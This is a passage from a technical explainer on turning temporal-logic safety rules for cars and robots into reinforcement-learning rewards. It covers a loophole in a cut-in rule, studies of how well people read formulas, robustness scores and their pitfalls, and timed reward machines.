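Another check is to run the formula on recordings of human drivers and look at what it flags. When Maierhofer and colleagues did this with R_G1, more than a third of the vehicles failed. This could mean that many people drive too close or that the formula is too strict. An engineer can tell which by watching a sample of the flagged recordings.

Replay would quickly expose the misprinted version of R_G1, whose exemption never applies to a cut-in that starts after the recording begins. Violations would cluster when another car enters the lane, even if the driver behind reacted well.

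Replay is much worse at finding formulas that are too lenient. Human drivers avoid collisions for their own reasons, so they rarely do the unsafe things a badly written rule would allow. A policy trained on a reward based on that rule has no separate incentive to avoid collisions, and R_G1 allows a lot of unsafe behavior.

### The loophole in R_G1

R_G1 places no limit on the distance during the 3-second exemption that follows a cut-in. In the earlier example, a car at 90 km/h cuts in 20 metres ahead of an ego vehicle at 120 km/h. If the ego vehicle doesn't brake, it closes the gap at 8.3 metres per second and hits the other car after 2.4 seconds, 0.6 seconds before the exemption ends. If the simulation ends at the crash, the trace satisfies R_G1.

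A separate rule against collisions would catch this crash, but it would still let the ego vehicle drive within a metre of the other car until the 3 seconds are up.

The exemption also restarts with every new cut-in. If a lorry keeps drifting over the line and back, cutting in every 3 seconds, a car behind it could follow at any distance for the whole journey without breaking the rule.

An obvious repair would be to forbid the gap from shrinking during the exemption, but this is impossible to obey. A car that is 30 km/h faster than the one in front keeps getting closer until it has slowed down to the same speed. A better rule concerns the response:

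always( historically[0,0.5] (too_close and faster) → braking ).

"Too_close" means that the other car is ahead in the same lane at less than the safe distance, "faster" means that the ego vehicle is faster than the other car, and "braking" means slowing by at least, say, 3 m/s². The half-second gives the car time to react. To handle the restarts, the designer could borrow the idea from the infrared lamps and grant no new exemption for a vehicle that has already cut in during the previous 10 seconds. The drawback is that a car whose neighbour really cuts in twice would break the rule without being at fault.

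The automatic checks described above would not reveal this loophole, because R_G1 doesn't contradict itself and its trigger occurs frequently. Somebody has to imagine a run that satisfies the formula but is still unacceptable.

### How well people read formulas

People are not good at checking whether a specification says what was meant. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found this when they tested 62 adults on a simple game of capture the flag. Each participant saw a map and an STL specification for the blue team's movements, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, some permitted plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy the specification.

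On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, but approving every specification without reading it would have scored about 50%, because half of them did guarantee a win.

Participants' errors leaned towards approval. They usually recognised a sound specification, but were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, although the question was about all plans. In safety work, this is the worse way to err because it lets flawed specifications through.

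Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly whether a question showed the raw formula, an indented English version or a decision tree, although they preferred the English. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole problem. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to do somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

The game was artificial and new to everyone who played it, so the 45% does not carry over to engineers reviewing rules they know well. It is still a poor result, given how freely researchers claim that temporal logic is interpretable. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim or a similar one, and found that none had tested it on people.

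Trained people make mistakes too. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a robot planning talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team then tested students from a university logic course, and researchers who already knew LTL, on translating English into LTL and LTL into English.

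| Group | Wrong when turning a formula into English | Wrong when turning English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Writing was harder than reading for every group. The most common writing error was leaving out an "always", as in the first attempt at Example A. When reading, many students forgot that "p until q" requires q to happen eventually, including nine of the 11 students in the last group.

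Some of the errors came from the English wording. Given "Blue will turn on", several students wrote a formula that required the light to change from off to on, but the intended meaning was only that it should be on now or later. A designer faces the same choice with "rise". The formulas had no time intervals, so the study gives no error rate for deadlines in seconds.

### Training and tools

In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether practice with concrete runs would help. They gave 55 people a similar game with two possible answers, valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%. One group only gave answers. The others also had to support their answers by steering the blue player through example runs. Calling a specification valid required three runs that satisfied it and won, while calling it invalid required one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these groups, a program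 also checked whether each run satisfied the formula.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Built example runs | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Built example runs, checked by a program | 67% | 40 minutes |

Spending twice as long improved accuracy very little, and the differences were not significant. But with only about 15 people per group after excluding those who gave up, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also covered only a single session.

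The results help to separate the skill of judging whether a given run satisfies a formula from the skill of thinking of a losing run. People working without the program were bad at the first, and 34% of the runs they submitted did not satisfy the specification. The program judges runs perfectly, but having it barely improved the final answers. Thinking of the losing run remained difficult. People who wrongly approved a flawed specification had often built good examples, but three winning runs don't show that a losing one is impossible.

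That suggests leaving the verdicts to software and asking people about runs instead of formulas. People don't need to know any logic to see that a car should not drive into the back of another. Hurley and colleagues propose that software could generate edge cases, such as runs that only just satisfy a specification, and show them to the reviewer. For R_G1, a search for the compliant run with the smallest gap would find the crash immediately. They did not test whether seeing such cases makes reviewers more accurate.

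*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* used STL Debugger, a program that evaluates a draft formula and generates example traces. By inspecting the results, the researchers found mismatches between their formulas and their intentions, and they considered the tool useful even for people with a background in logic, like themselves. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) hides the formula from the user, who only labels traces and answers questions in ordinary language while the software works out the specification. It produces a version of LTL, so deadlines in seconds would first have to be converted to numbers of steps.

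Better names for operators may also help a little. Greenman and colleagues found that students misunderstood an operator called "after", which refers to the next step. The students seemed to do better when the course renamed it "next_state".

### What a formula cannot audit

A verdict depends on how accurately the trace records what happened. If the car's perception software never detects a pedestrian, the trigger in Example A never occurs, and the car's log satisfies the formula however fast the car drove past. Drone footage of the same street would show the pedestrian, so a trace built from it would violate a formula that starts from "pedestrian on the road", and both verdicts would be reproducible.

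Measurement errors cause a milder version of the same problem. At 60 km/h, R_G1 requires a gap of more than 5.7 metres. If the true gap is 5.5 metres but the car's radar reads 5.9, the car passes its own audit even though it violated the requirement.

Independent recordings help, but the designer must then decide whether to judge the car by what they show or by its own log. A rule checked against the recordings holds the car responsible for pedestrians that no sensor could have seen, but checking only the log would excuse violations caused by bad sensors. The designer can write both versions of the rule and report the results separately, which at least shows how much of the compliance depends on using the car's own log.

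No check on formulas can find a hazard that nobody wrote down. ISO 26262 requires completeness, but *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* points out that engineers can define completeness only relative to something else, such as an earlier hazard analysis. If that analysis left out cargo falling from a lorry, a specification with no rule about falling cargo counts as complete. It can also pass every consistency and vacuity check, and a car that drives into the cargo may satisfy all its formulas. Engineers can look for such gaps by reviewing simulated crashes in which the car broke no rule, but this finds only hazards that someone thought to put in the simulator.

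## Training on how far a formula is satisfied

Even a formula that passes all these checks gives only a yes or no at the end of a run. This is a poor training signal because a near miss counts the same as a total failure. STL also defines a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the score is the margin of satisfaction or violation. Researchers have used this score as a reward for simulated and real robots. Huang and colleagues used it with recorded motorway traffic, which a later section covers.

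### Calculating the score

The calculation first turns each predicate into a margin. "Speed below 1 m/s" becomes 1 − speed, so a car moving at 0.5 m/s scores 0.5 and one moving at 4 m/s scores −3. A few rules then combine the margins.

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| not p | the score of p with its sign reversed |
| p and q | the smaller of the two scores |
| p or q | the larger of the two scores |
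| if p then q | the larger of q's score and p's score with its sign reversed |
| always[a,b] p | the smallest score of p in the interval |
| eventually[a,b] p | the largest score of p in the interval |

For "p until q", each moment in the interval gets a value equal to the smaller of q's score at that moment and p's lowest score before it. The formula's score is the largest of these values.

With a looser definition of stopping, the braking part of Example A is "eventually[0,2] speed < 1". Here are three runs with the speed measured every half-second.

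| Run | Speeds (m/s) | Margins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just in time | 8, 6, 4, 2, 0.5 | −7, −5, −3, −1, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Too late | 8, 6.3, 4.6, 2.9, 1.2 | −7, −5.3, −3.6, −1.9, −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Early | 8, 4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −7, −3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

A score of 0.5 means the verdict would stay the same if every speed were off by less than 0.5 m/s. The late run scores −0.2 and a car that stayed at 8 m/s would score −7, so the training algorithm receives a higher score for braking.

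In the early run, the car slows down a second sooner than in the first run, but the score is the same. Training on this score rewards the car for reaching a lower minimum speed, but not for slowing down sooner.

The trigger in Example A, "Rise(detected)", causes another difficulty because it is either true or false and has no natural margin. The designer has to invent one, such as 1 for true and −1 for false. By the "if … then" rule, the score at the moment of detection can then never fall below −1. Every car that stays above 2 m/s for the whole 2 seconds scores −1, so slowing from 8 m/s to 3 m/s doesn't improve the score. Using 100 and −100 instead removes this floor.

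### Measuring the margin in time

To reward an early stop, the designer can measure the margin in time instead of speed. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) counts how many steps a predicate keeps its current truth value. The "left" version counts backwards from each moment and the "right" version counts forwards. The count is positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. The rules for "and", "eventually" and the other operators stay the same.

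Suppose the car in the three runs had been driving for some time before it detected the pedestrian. In the first run, the speed drops below 1 m/s only at the last measurement, so the predicate has been true for zero steps and the left score is 0. In the early run, the predicate has been true for two steps by then, so the score is 2 steps, or one second. The car could have reacted that much later and still met the deadline. The late run gets a negative score.

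*Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) also interprets the score as the number of steps by which the predicates can shift, even by different amounts, without changing whether the formula is satisfied.

A time-based score of zero can mean that a run met the requirement or that it missed it. On the right version of the score, a car that drops below 1 m/s only at the deadline scores 0, and so does a car that does so one measurement late. Rodionova and colleagues also point out that the score jumps as a run changes, which rules out gradient-based optimisation. They computed their plans with integer programming, which required a linear model of the machine. Reinforcement learning requires neither such a model nor the gradient of the reward.

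In *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated warehouse robot to maximise the probability of meeting a required time margin. On a grid of 36 squares, the robot had to reach a storage area and stay there briefly. It succeeded in 96.7% of 1,000 test runs and had the required two-step margin in 96.3%. On a harder task, patrolling between two loading stations, it succeeded in 64.8% of runs and had a one-step margin in 55%.

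These results don't show how much the time-based objective helped, because Wang and colleagues did not train a comparison policy without it. They also calculated each run's tolerance to delay instead of testing it by delaying the robot. A designer might get a similar effect more simply by training with a 1.5-second deadline and testing with the real 2-second deadline.

### From one score to a reward at every step

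Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards from individual steps, but the robustness score is one number for a whole run. The score also depends on earlier states, not just the current one. A car moving at 3 m/s may have stopped for the pedestrian and driven off, or may never have stopped.

In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) dealt with both problems for formulas that begin with "always" or "eventually". They first replaced the current state with a short history, long enough to evaluate the part of the formula inside the outer operator. In one of their tasks, a robot on a grid of 16 squares had to visit each of two regions at least once in every 2-step window. The state had to include the robot's last three positions, which increased the number of states from 16 to 676.

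For Example A, the history would contain 21 snapshots at ten control steps a second and 101 at fifty. That is wasteful, because with a single pedestrian, the time since detection and the lowest speed so far are enough.

They then replaced the maximum with a smooth approximation:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) × log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ)).

This approximation is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most (log n)/β. The expression inside the logarithm is a sum, so the reward at each step can be one of its terms, e^(βx). For an "always" formula, the reward at each step is −e^(−βx).

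The constant β is hard to choose. With β = 1, the late run above still gets a positive smoothed score, 0.0015. With five measurements, a β above about 8 guarantees that a miss of 0.2 m/s gets a negative score. Aksaray and colleagues used 50, but they warn that a large β slows learning. At β = 50, a step with a margin of 0.5 gets a reward of about 72 billion, while a near miss with a margin of −0.2 gets 0.00005.

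Giving the reward at every step also changes which behaviour scores highest. The early run receives the 72 billion points three times and the just-in-time run only once, so this reward favours stopping early even though the robustness score does not. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect with the same kind of reward. Their robot stayed in the storage area until the end of the run, much longer than the formula required.

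In the two-region task, Aksaray and colleagues compared this reward with a yes-or-no reward, which gave no credit for near misses. After 2,000 training runs each, the policy trained on the score satisfied the formula in 93.6% of test runs, and the policy trained on the yes-or-no reward in 73.2%. In their explanation, partial credit guides the search, while an algorithm given a yes-or-no reward has to find a compliant run by chance.

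Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, tried the score on a physical robot. They designed truncated linear temporal logic, which has robustness scores but does not require time limits. They reasoned that designers often don't know how long each part of a task should take, and that a badly chosen limit might make the task impossible. Their experiments therefore tested the order of events, not deadlines.

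In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required the robot to reach the slot, never hit the table or the toaster, and keep its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open afterwards. For comparison, the researchers wrote a reward by hand from the distances to the slot and the toaster and the position of the gripper, with three manually tuned weights. The policy trained on the formula succeeded in all 10 trials, while the policy trained on the handwritten reward never learned when to open the gripper.

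The comparison partly reflects how hard it is to tune weights on a real robot, where a thorough search would take too long. In simulation, where a more systematic search was possible, a hand-written reward did about as well as the formula at reaching a goal past obstacles. It fell clearly behind only when the arm had to visit three goals in order.

### The worst moment and the choice of units

Because "and" and "always" take the minimum, the worst part of a run determines the score. Suppose a car meets three pedestrians on one drive. For the first, it slows only to 4 m/s before the deadline, so the margin is −3. For each of the other two, the margin is −1. If the policy learns to stop for those two, their margins rise to 0.5, but the drive's score stays at −3.

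Time-based scores have the same weakness. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) gives an example in which a run completes one subtask but fails another, and the failure dominates the score.

Li and colleagues see the minimum as an advantage because it focuses training on the part of the task that limits the score. This works if the robot can improve on that part. In Example A, the first pedestrian may have appeared when the car was already going too fast to stop in 2 seconds. Braking could not then make the margin positive, and the policy gets no credit for handling the other two pedestrians well.

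Smoothing the minimum helps only if β is small. With β = 1, learning to stop for the other two pedestrians raises the drive's score by 0.18, but with β = 50 the improvement is too small to matter. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) instead adds a separate reward for progress on each part of the task and a penalty for every step the robot spends breaking a safety rule. Without this penalty, a robot that has already broken an "always" rule could keep breaking it without losing any more reward, unless the violation got worse.

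The minimum also compares quantities with different units. Suppose a formula requires a car to be slower than 1 m/s and more than 2 metres from a pedestrian, and the car is travelling at 0.5 m/s, 2.8 metres away. The margins are 0.5 m/s and 0.8 metres, so the score is 0.5 and only a lower speed would raise it. If the designer measures speed in kilometres per hour, the first margin becomes 1.8, so the score is 0.8 and only a larger distance would raise it. The designer's choice of units therefore changes which quantity the policy learns to improve, even though the car satisfies the formula either way.

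Li and colleagues had to rescale the gripper's margin by hand for this reason. Designers can instead divide each margin by its normal range, but they have to choose that range, and halving it doubles the scaled margin. They are therefore still choosing weights, as they would in a hand-written reward. These weights are somewhat safer because they can never change whether a run counts as compliant.

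### When a higher average means more violations

Training maximises the average score over many runs, and a high average can hide frequent violations. Suppose one policy scores 1.0 in 60% of runs and −0.5 in the other 40%. Its average is

0.6 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Another policy scores 0.1 in every run, so it never violates the formula. Training still favors the first policy, which violates it in four runs out of ten.

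Krsmanović and Finkbeiner describe the same problem and prove a limited guarantee. Ignoring discounting and their extra penalties, the probability that a policy satisfies the formula is at least its average score divided by the highest possible score. If the highest possible score is 1.0, this lower bound is 40% for the first policy and 10% for the second, even though the second complies every time. An engineer who watches only the average score during training could therefore misjudge which policy is safer.

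They also prove that the policy with the highest return does satisfy the formula if nothing in the environment is random and a run with a positive score, after any safety penalties, is always possible. Road traffic doesn't meet the first condition.

The exponential rewards can make matters worse. Aksaray and colleagues' proof treats maximising the average of the summed exponentials as equivalent to maximising the average of the sum's logarithm, which is not generally true when outcomes are random. For an "eventually" formula with β = 50, a single step with a margin of 0.5 in just 1% of runs adds about 720 million to the average reward, while a step with a margin of 0.1 in every run adds only 148, so training would choose the policy that almost always fails. The bias is reversed for an "always" formula, because a single serious violation lowers the total reward by more than any number of comfortable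 margins can make up.

The most direct fix is to give a run a reward of 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward is then the satisfaction rate, so the policy that always complies scores 1.0 and the other scores 0.6. The drawback is that runs no longer get partial credit, which probably explains the 73.2% in Aksaray and colleagues' experiment. A designer could train on the robustness score until the policy complies fairly often, then switch to the satisfaction rate.

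Another option is to cap the score at a small positive value. With a cap of 0.1, the first policy averages −0.14 and the second still averages 0.1. Small violations still score higher than large ones, but a wide margin in one run can no longer make up for a violation in another.

A capped score can still favour frequent small violations over rare large ones. A policy that misses by 0.01 in half of its runs averages 0.045, while one that misses by 1.0 in a tenth of its runs averages −0.01. A regulator who limits the number of missed deadlines would prefer the second policy.

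### Building rewards from the parts of a formula

More recent methods rely less on a single score for the whole formula. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner arrange STL formulas in a tree, with branches for tasks that the robot must do in sequence or at the same time. They train the policy on small branches first and then on larger ones. When a simulated robot only had to visit places in order or repeatedly, it satisfied the formula in every test run with an ordinary robustness reward. The tree method helped when the robot had to reach a goal and avoid hazards. On a grid, the robot satisfied the formula in 85% of runs with the tree method and 74% with the ordinary reward. With continuous movement, it did so in 64% of runs with the tree method and none with the ordinary reward.

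*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) splits a formula into goals the robot must reach and conditions it must maintain, and chooses a time for each goal. For example, "visit A and B within 160 steps" might become "be at A at step 35 and at B at step 120". The policy receives this schedule as input, along with a clock and flags that record the robot's progress. During training, half the schedules are random, 40% come from a search guided by the algorithm's estimate of which schedules will work, and the rest are the best found so far.

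With fixed times, the algorithm can give a reward at every step. It rewards the robot for getting closer to the next goal, adds 20 points for each goal reached and another 20 for completing them all, and deducts points for breaking a condition. It also uses the robustness score at the end of the run. Meng and colleagues set the weights by hand, and the deduction varies from 1.5 to 3.5 points depending on the robot.

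Meng and colleagues tested five simulated robots on ten formulas each. TGPO succeeded in 86% of runs with a drone and 62% with a four-legged robot, while most of the other methods stayed below 10% on both. Aksaray and colleagues' method came close to TGPO only on the simplest robot, a point moving on a plane, where it succeeded in 84% of runs and TGPO in 88%. On that robot, the success of methods that rely on a history or a memory of past states fell sharply when the tasks were lengthened to as many as 1,000 steps. The comparison favored the other methods, which had ten attempts at each task and kept the best, while TGPO had one.

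Meng and colleagues also removed parts of the reward to see which ones mattered, again using the point on a plane.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness score only | 12% |
| Score and penalty for broken conditions | 47% |
| Score, penalty and bonus for each goal | 50% |
| Score, penalty and distance to the next goal | 85% |
| Full method | 89% |

Most of the improvement came from basing the reward on distance to the next goal, an old technique in hand-written rewards. The formula was still useful because it determined which goal came next and when.

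The published version of TGPO cannot handle Example A. Meng and colleagues exclude formulas that contain "or", and "if detected, then stop" is equivalent to "not detected or stop". They also exclude formulas that place "eventually" directly inside "always", because these would need a separate time variable for every moment when the deadline could start.

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) avoids the robustness score during training. The method first calculates a "tube", a region of permitted states that changes over time. Any run that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. At each step, the reward is higher the further the state is from the tube's walls. The policy needs only the current state and the time.

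One version of this reward is a weighted sum of the margins for different quantities, so a comfortable margin in one quantity can hide a violation in another. In a test with a pole balanced on a moving cart, the cart slightly left its tube while it was required to stay within a target region. Jagabathula and colleagues count the smooth recovery as an advantage of their method, but acknowledge that even a brief departure could cause a collision in a safety-critical setting.

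A tube is also poorly suited to a deadline that starts unpredictably. In the experiments, each policy trained on a fixed timetable, and training took between 15 minutes and an hour. In Example A, the two-second deadline starts whenever a pedestrian appears, so the policy would have to learn to follow many different tubes.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) converts a formula into a small program that updates its score at every step. For "eventually", the program stores the highest value so far, and for "always" the lowest, so it doesn't need to keep the whole history. Every predicate has a value between 0 and 1. In a pole-balancing task, balance has a value of 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at a tilt of about 12 degrees. If the robot breaks a safety rule, the program gives a reward of zero or a fixed penalty for the rest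 of the run. Designers still choose weights when they have several requirements. In the pole-balancing task, balance had twice the weight of reaching the goal.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared these graded rewards with yes-or-no versions of the same formulas and with each task's original hand-written reward on 12 benchmark tasks. They measured task completion on a separate scale, averaged over training. The graded rewards did better than the yes-or-no ones on 11 tasks, sometimes by a wide margin, such as 72% against 45% for swinging up a pendulum. The exception was a small grid world. Straight-line distances can mislead a policy in such environments because they ignore obstacles.

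The hand-written rewards beat the graded ones on nine of the 12 tasks, including a small safety test in which the hand-written rewards scored 97% and the graded ones 77%. The comparison was not quite even, because some of the hand-written rewards used information that the robot could not observe and the formulas did not use. The results still suggest that Li and colleagues' toaster result does not generalise to tasks that already have a good hand-written reward.

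The logic behind these graded rewards does not yet have time intervals, so a designer would have to convert Example A's 2 seconds into a number of control steps. A designer can also train on a formula with a reward machine, which is a finite-state machine that outputs rewards. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this method to STL.

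## Training with automata and clocks

A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the simulation. It bases the reward on how far the task has progressed as well as on what the robot is doing now. At every control step, the simulator sends it the events that just happened, such as "pedestrian detected" or "car stopped". The machine changes state if one of its rules applies, then outputs a reward. With clocks added, the rules can also depend on elapsed time.

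### Rewarding progress

In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) trained a simulated agent to pick up a key and unlock a door. Their reward machine starts in the state "no key". It changes to "has key" when the agent picks up the key and to "door open" when the agent unlocks the door, and each change of state has its own reward. For each grid size, they trained five policies with this machine and five with the task's usual reward, which the agent receives only for opening the door.

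On a 12-by-12 grid, the policies trained with the machine finished in 27 steps on average. Those trained without it averaged 926 steps, because most of them never opened the door. The advantage was also large on the 6-by-6 grid but disappeared on the 7-by-7 grid, so five training runs per grid give only a rough estimate of it.

An automaton's memory can also fix a reward that no choice of penalty could fix. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that applies to a robot with two routes to a goal. On the bumpy route, the robot always hits a wall once. On the risky route, it usually hits nothing, but with probability p it gets permanently stuck against a wall. The designer wants as many runs as possible to reach the goal without hitting a wall, so the robot should always take the risky route.

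Suppose the robot gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses r points for each step of contact, and the discount factor is 0.8. If p is 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the risky route score higher. If p is 0.3, no value of r does, because a stuck robot loses points at every step, so raising r lowers the risky route's score more than the bumpy route's. A reward machine can solve this with a state for "has touched a wall" in which the goal is worth nothing. The bumpy route then always scores zero, and the risky route scores higher for every p below 1.

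Rewarding partial progress can produce a policy that completes only part of the task. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues found this with a cart that had to balance a pole while moving to region A on its left and then region B on its right. The machine gave 1 point per step at first, 2 after the cart had reached A, and 10 for each step in B. Some policies stayed on the left and collected about 800 points per run, because training had not found the behaviour of going on to B, which would have earned about 3,000.

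They fixed this with another machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 consecutive steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs then reached about 3,000 points. The machine could not end a 500-step episode before step 400, so a policy that got stuck lost at most about 200 points, but that was evidently enough to keep policies from getting stuck.

The condition is itself an STL formula. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues used similar formulas as events in a motorway simulation, where one event was "a car in front has been too close for 10 steps". The program that checks the formula tracks the time, so an ordinary reward machine can respond to a duration. The designers still had to choose the size of each penalty. Changing the penalty for staying out of the right-hand lane changed how often the trained policy drove in that lane.

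### Example A as a timed machine

Roy and colleagues add clocks to the reward machine itself, an idea they take from timed automata. A rule in their timed reward machines can compare a clock with a constant and reset clocks to zero. The machine can give a one-time reward or penalty when it changes state, and it can also reward or penalize the time it spends in a state.

Example A, stopping within 2 seconds of detecting a pedestrian, needs one clock and three states. The machine is in "clear" when no deadline is running, in "deadline running" after a detection, and in "late" after a missed deadline.

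| Current state | Condition | Next state | Clock | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Car detects a pedestrian | Deadline running | Reset to 0 | 0 |
| Deadline running | Car has stopped and clock is at most 2 seconds | Clear | Unchanged | 0 |
| Deadline running | Clock is above 2 seconds | Late | Unchanged | −4 |
| Late | Car is still moving | Late | Unchanged | −0.5 per step |
| Late | Car has stopped | Clear | Unchanged | 0 |

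Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second, detects a pedestrian 5 seconds into the run, brakes softly, and stops 2.4 seconds after the detection. When the car detects the pedestrian, the machine resets its clock and enters "deadline running". At 7.0 seconds, the clock reads 2.0 and the car is still moving, but it has not yet missed the deadline. At 7.1 seconds, the clock reads 2.1, so the machine deducts 4 points and enters "late". The car is still moving at 7.2 and 7.3 seconds, so the machine deducts another point. At 7.4 seconds, the car has stopped, and the machine returns to "clear".

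Soft braking loses 6 points in total, including the 1 point for discomfort from the earlier braking example. Hard braking stops the car in time and loses only the 4 points for discomfort.

One clock is enough to decide whether a run satisfies Example A, however many pedestrians appear. If another pedestrian appears while the clock is running, any stop that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one, so the machine does not need to reset the clock or start another. The designer needs a separate clock for each pedestrian only if the reward must penalize each missed deadline.

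### Making the reward Markov again

The machine's rewards depend on its own state and clocks, so both have to be added to the environment's state to form a combined state, as the 3-second indicator counter was in Example B. At each step, the simulator determines the environment's next state, and the machine's rules determine its own next state and clock readings. The reward then depends only on the current combined state and what happens in that step, so it is Markov, and standard algorithms work without modification. The policy takes the combined state as input, so the machine also has to run on board the finished car.

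Tracking the machine state and the clock increases the number of states. At ten steps a second, the clock in Example A has 22 possible readings: every tenth of a second from 0 to 2.0, and "more than 2.0". With three machine states, there can be up to 66 combined states for every state of the environment. This adds only a few inputs to a neural network, but it matters much more for algorithms that store a separate value for every combination, which is the kind Roy and colleagues used.

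### Choosing how long to wait

In the version by Roy and colleagues, the policy chooses a delay along with each action, and the action itself takes one time unit. They illustrate this with an agent that moves from a start, through two stops, to a goal. The agent earns 5 points for reaching the first stop and 10 for reaching the goal. It loses 2 points for each time unit it waits at the start, 1 at the first stop and 4 at the second.

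Two runs each wait for two time units at the start and one more unit later on. With a discount factor of 0.9, their returns are:

- extra wait at the first stop: [5 − 2(1 + 0.9)] + 0.9³ × (−1) + 0.9⁵ × 10 ≈ 6.4
- extra wait at the second stop: [5 − 2(1 + 0.9)] + 0.9³ × 0 + 0.9⁴ × (10 − 4) ≈ 5.1

The runs take the same actions and reach the goal 6 time units after the start. They differ only in where the agent waited. An ordinary reward machine could not distinguish them, because it has no delays to penalize.

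Each exponent is the time at which the agent makes a decision, so a lump sum is not discounted for the delay immediately before it. The 10 points keep 66% of their value in the second calculation, compared with 59% in the first. Discounting could therefore fail to discourage late arrival as the designer intended, so the penalty for waiting has to discourage it.

If delays can be any real number, there may be no best policy. Roy and colleagues give an example in which the agent must wait more than zero time units but less than one. Waiting 0.1 units gives a return of about 11.13, and shorter waits bring the return closer to 11.3, but waiting zero units breaks the rule and gives −3.7. Any permitted wait can be shortened to get a higher return, so training can only get close to 11.3. With whole-number delays, a best policy exists, but in this example it performs poorly because waiting zero units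 or one unit gives a negative return.

A car that acts at fixed time steps always has a shortest permitted wait, so it avoids the mathematical problem. But if the reward penalizes waiting, a car trained on Example B will still learn to move sideways as soon as the clock reaches 3.0 seconds, with no allowance for an indicator that comes on slightly late. A designer who wants a margin has to put it in the rule, for example by training with a minimum wait of 3.5 seconds.

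### Tests on small grids

Roy and colleagues tested their machines on two standard toy problems. In Taxi, the agent picks up a passenger on a small grid and drives to a destination. In their version of Frozen Lake, the agent visits three goals in order while avoiding ten holes, and its moves succeed 80% of the time. The machines added deadlines and requirements to move slowly.

One method for handling continuous time divides each time unit into halves or fifths. Another considers only clock readings at or very near whole numbers, because the best delays tend to lie there. The second method often produced higher returns than whole-number clocks when the task required long delays.

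The algorithm can also get extra training data from the machine's rules. After each simulated step, it calculates, without further simulation, what the reward would have been if the clock had read slightly more or less, or if the agent had waited a different length of time. In both environments, the extra data led to higher returns and shorter runs.

The number of combined states varied enormously:

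| Task | Environment states | Machine states | Combined states, whole-number clocks | Combined states, continuous clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, machine 1 | 500 | 6 | 51,000 | 1,402,500 |
| Taxi, machine 2 | 500 | 5 | 127,500 | 23,358,000 |
| Frozen Lake, machine 1 | 64 | 4 | 13,056 | 2,242,368 |
| Frozen Lake, machine 2 | 64 | 4 | 768 | 2,880 |

The 51,000 is 500 × 6 × 17, and the 17 is consistent with one clock that counts from 0 to 15 and then stays at "more than 15". Training was easier than these totals suggest. The algorithm visited fewer than 6,000 combined states in every test, because most combinations cannot occur, and learning took between 35 seconds and six minutes.

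A time limit added far more states and training in another version of Frozen Lake. *Event-Triggered and Time-Triggered Duration Calculus for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Dole, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) used a 4-by-4 grid on which the agent slips more often than not. With a rule against repeating an action immediately, there were 877 combined states, and after 300,000 training runs the policy succeeded 77.6% of the time, close to the best possible rate of 78.0%. Adding a limit of 60 time units raised the number of combined states to 138,286. After 75 million training runs, which took almost three hours, the policy succeeded 31% of the time, compared with a best possible rate of 39%.

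The pattern of rewards matters as well as the number of states. Roy and colleagues set a Taxi task with three timing conditions. The taxi had to pick up the passenger after at least 12 time units, visit a green zone within the next 15, and reach the destination within 15 more. One machine gave 1 point for completing the whole task and nothing otherwise, and training with it did not produce a policy that reliably met all three conditions. With a machine that also rewarded meeting each condition, the policy learned to meet them one after another and completed the task.

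This is only one task, but the explanation is convincing. An agent that explores at random will almost never meet three timing conditions in a row, so it will almost never receive the single point. Rewarding each condition once, when the machine changes state, is also safer than giving a reward at every step, as in the cart-and-pole task, because the policy can't collect more reward by staying where it is.

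### Building the machine from an STL formula

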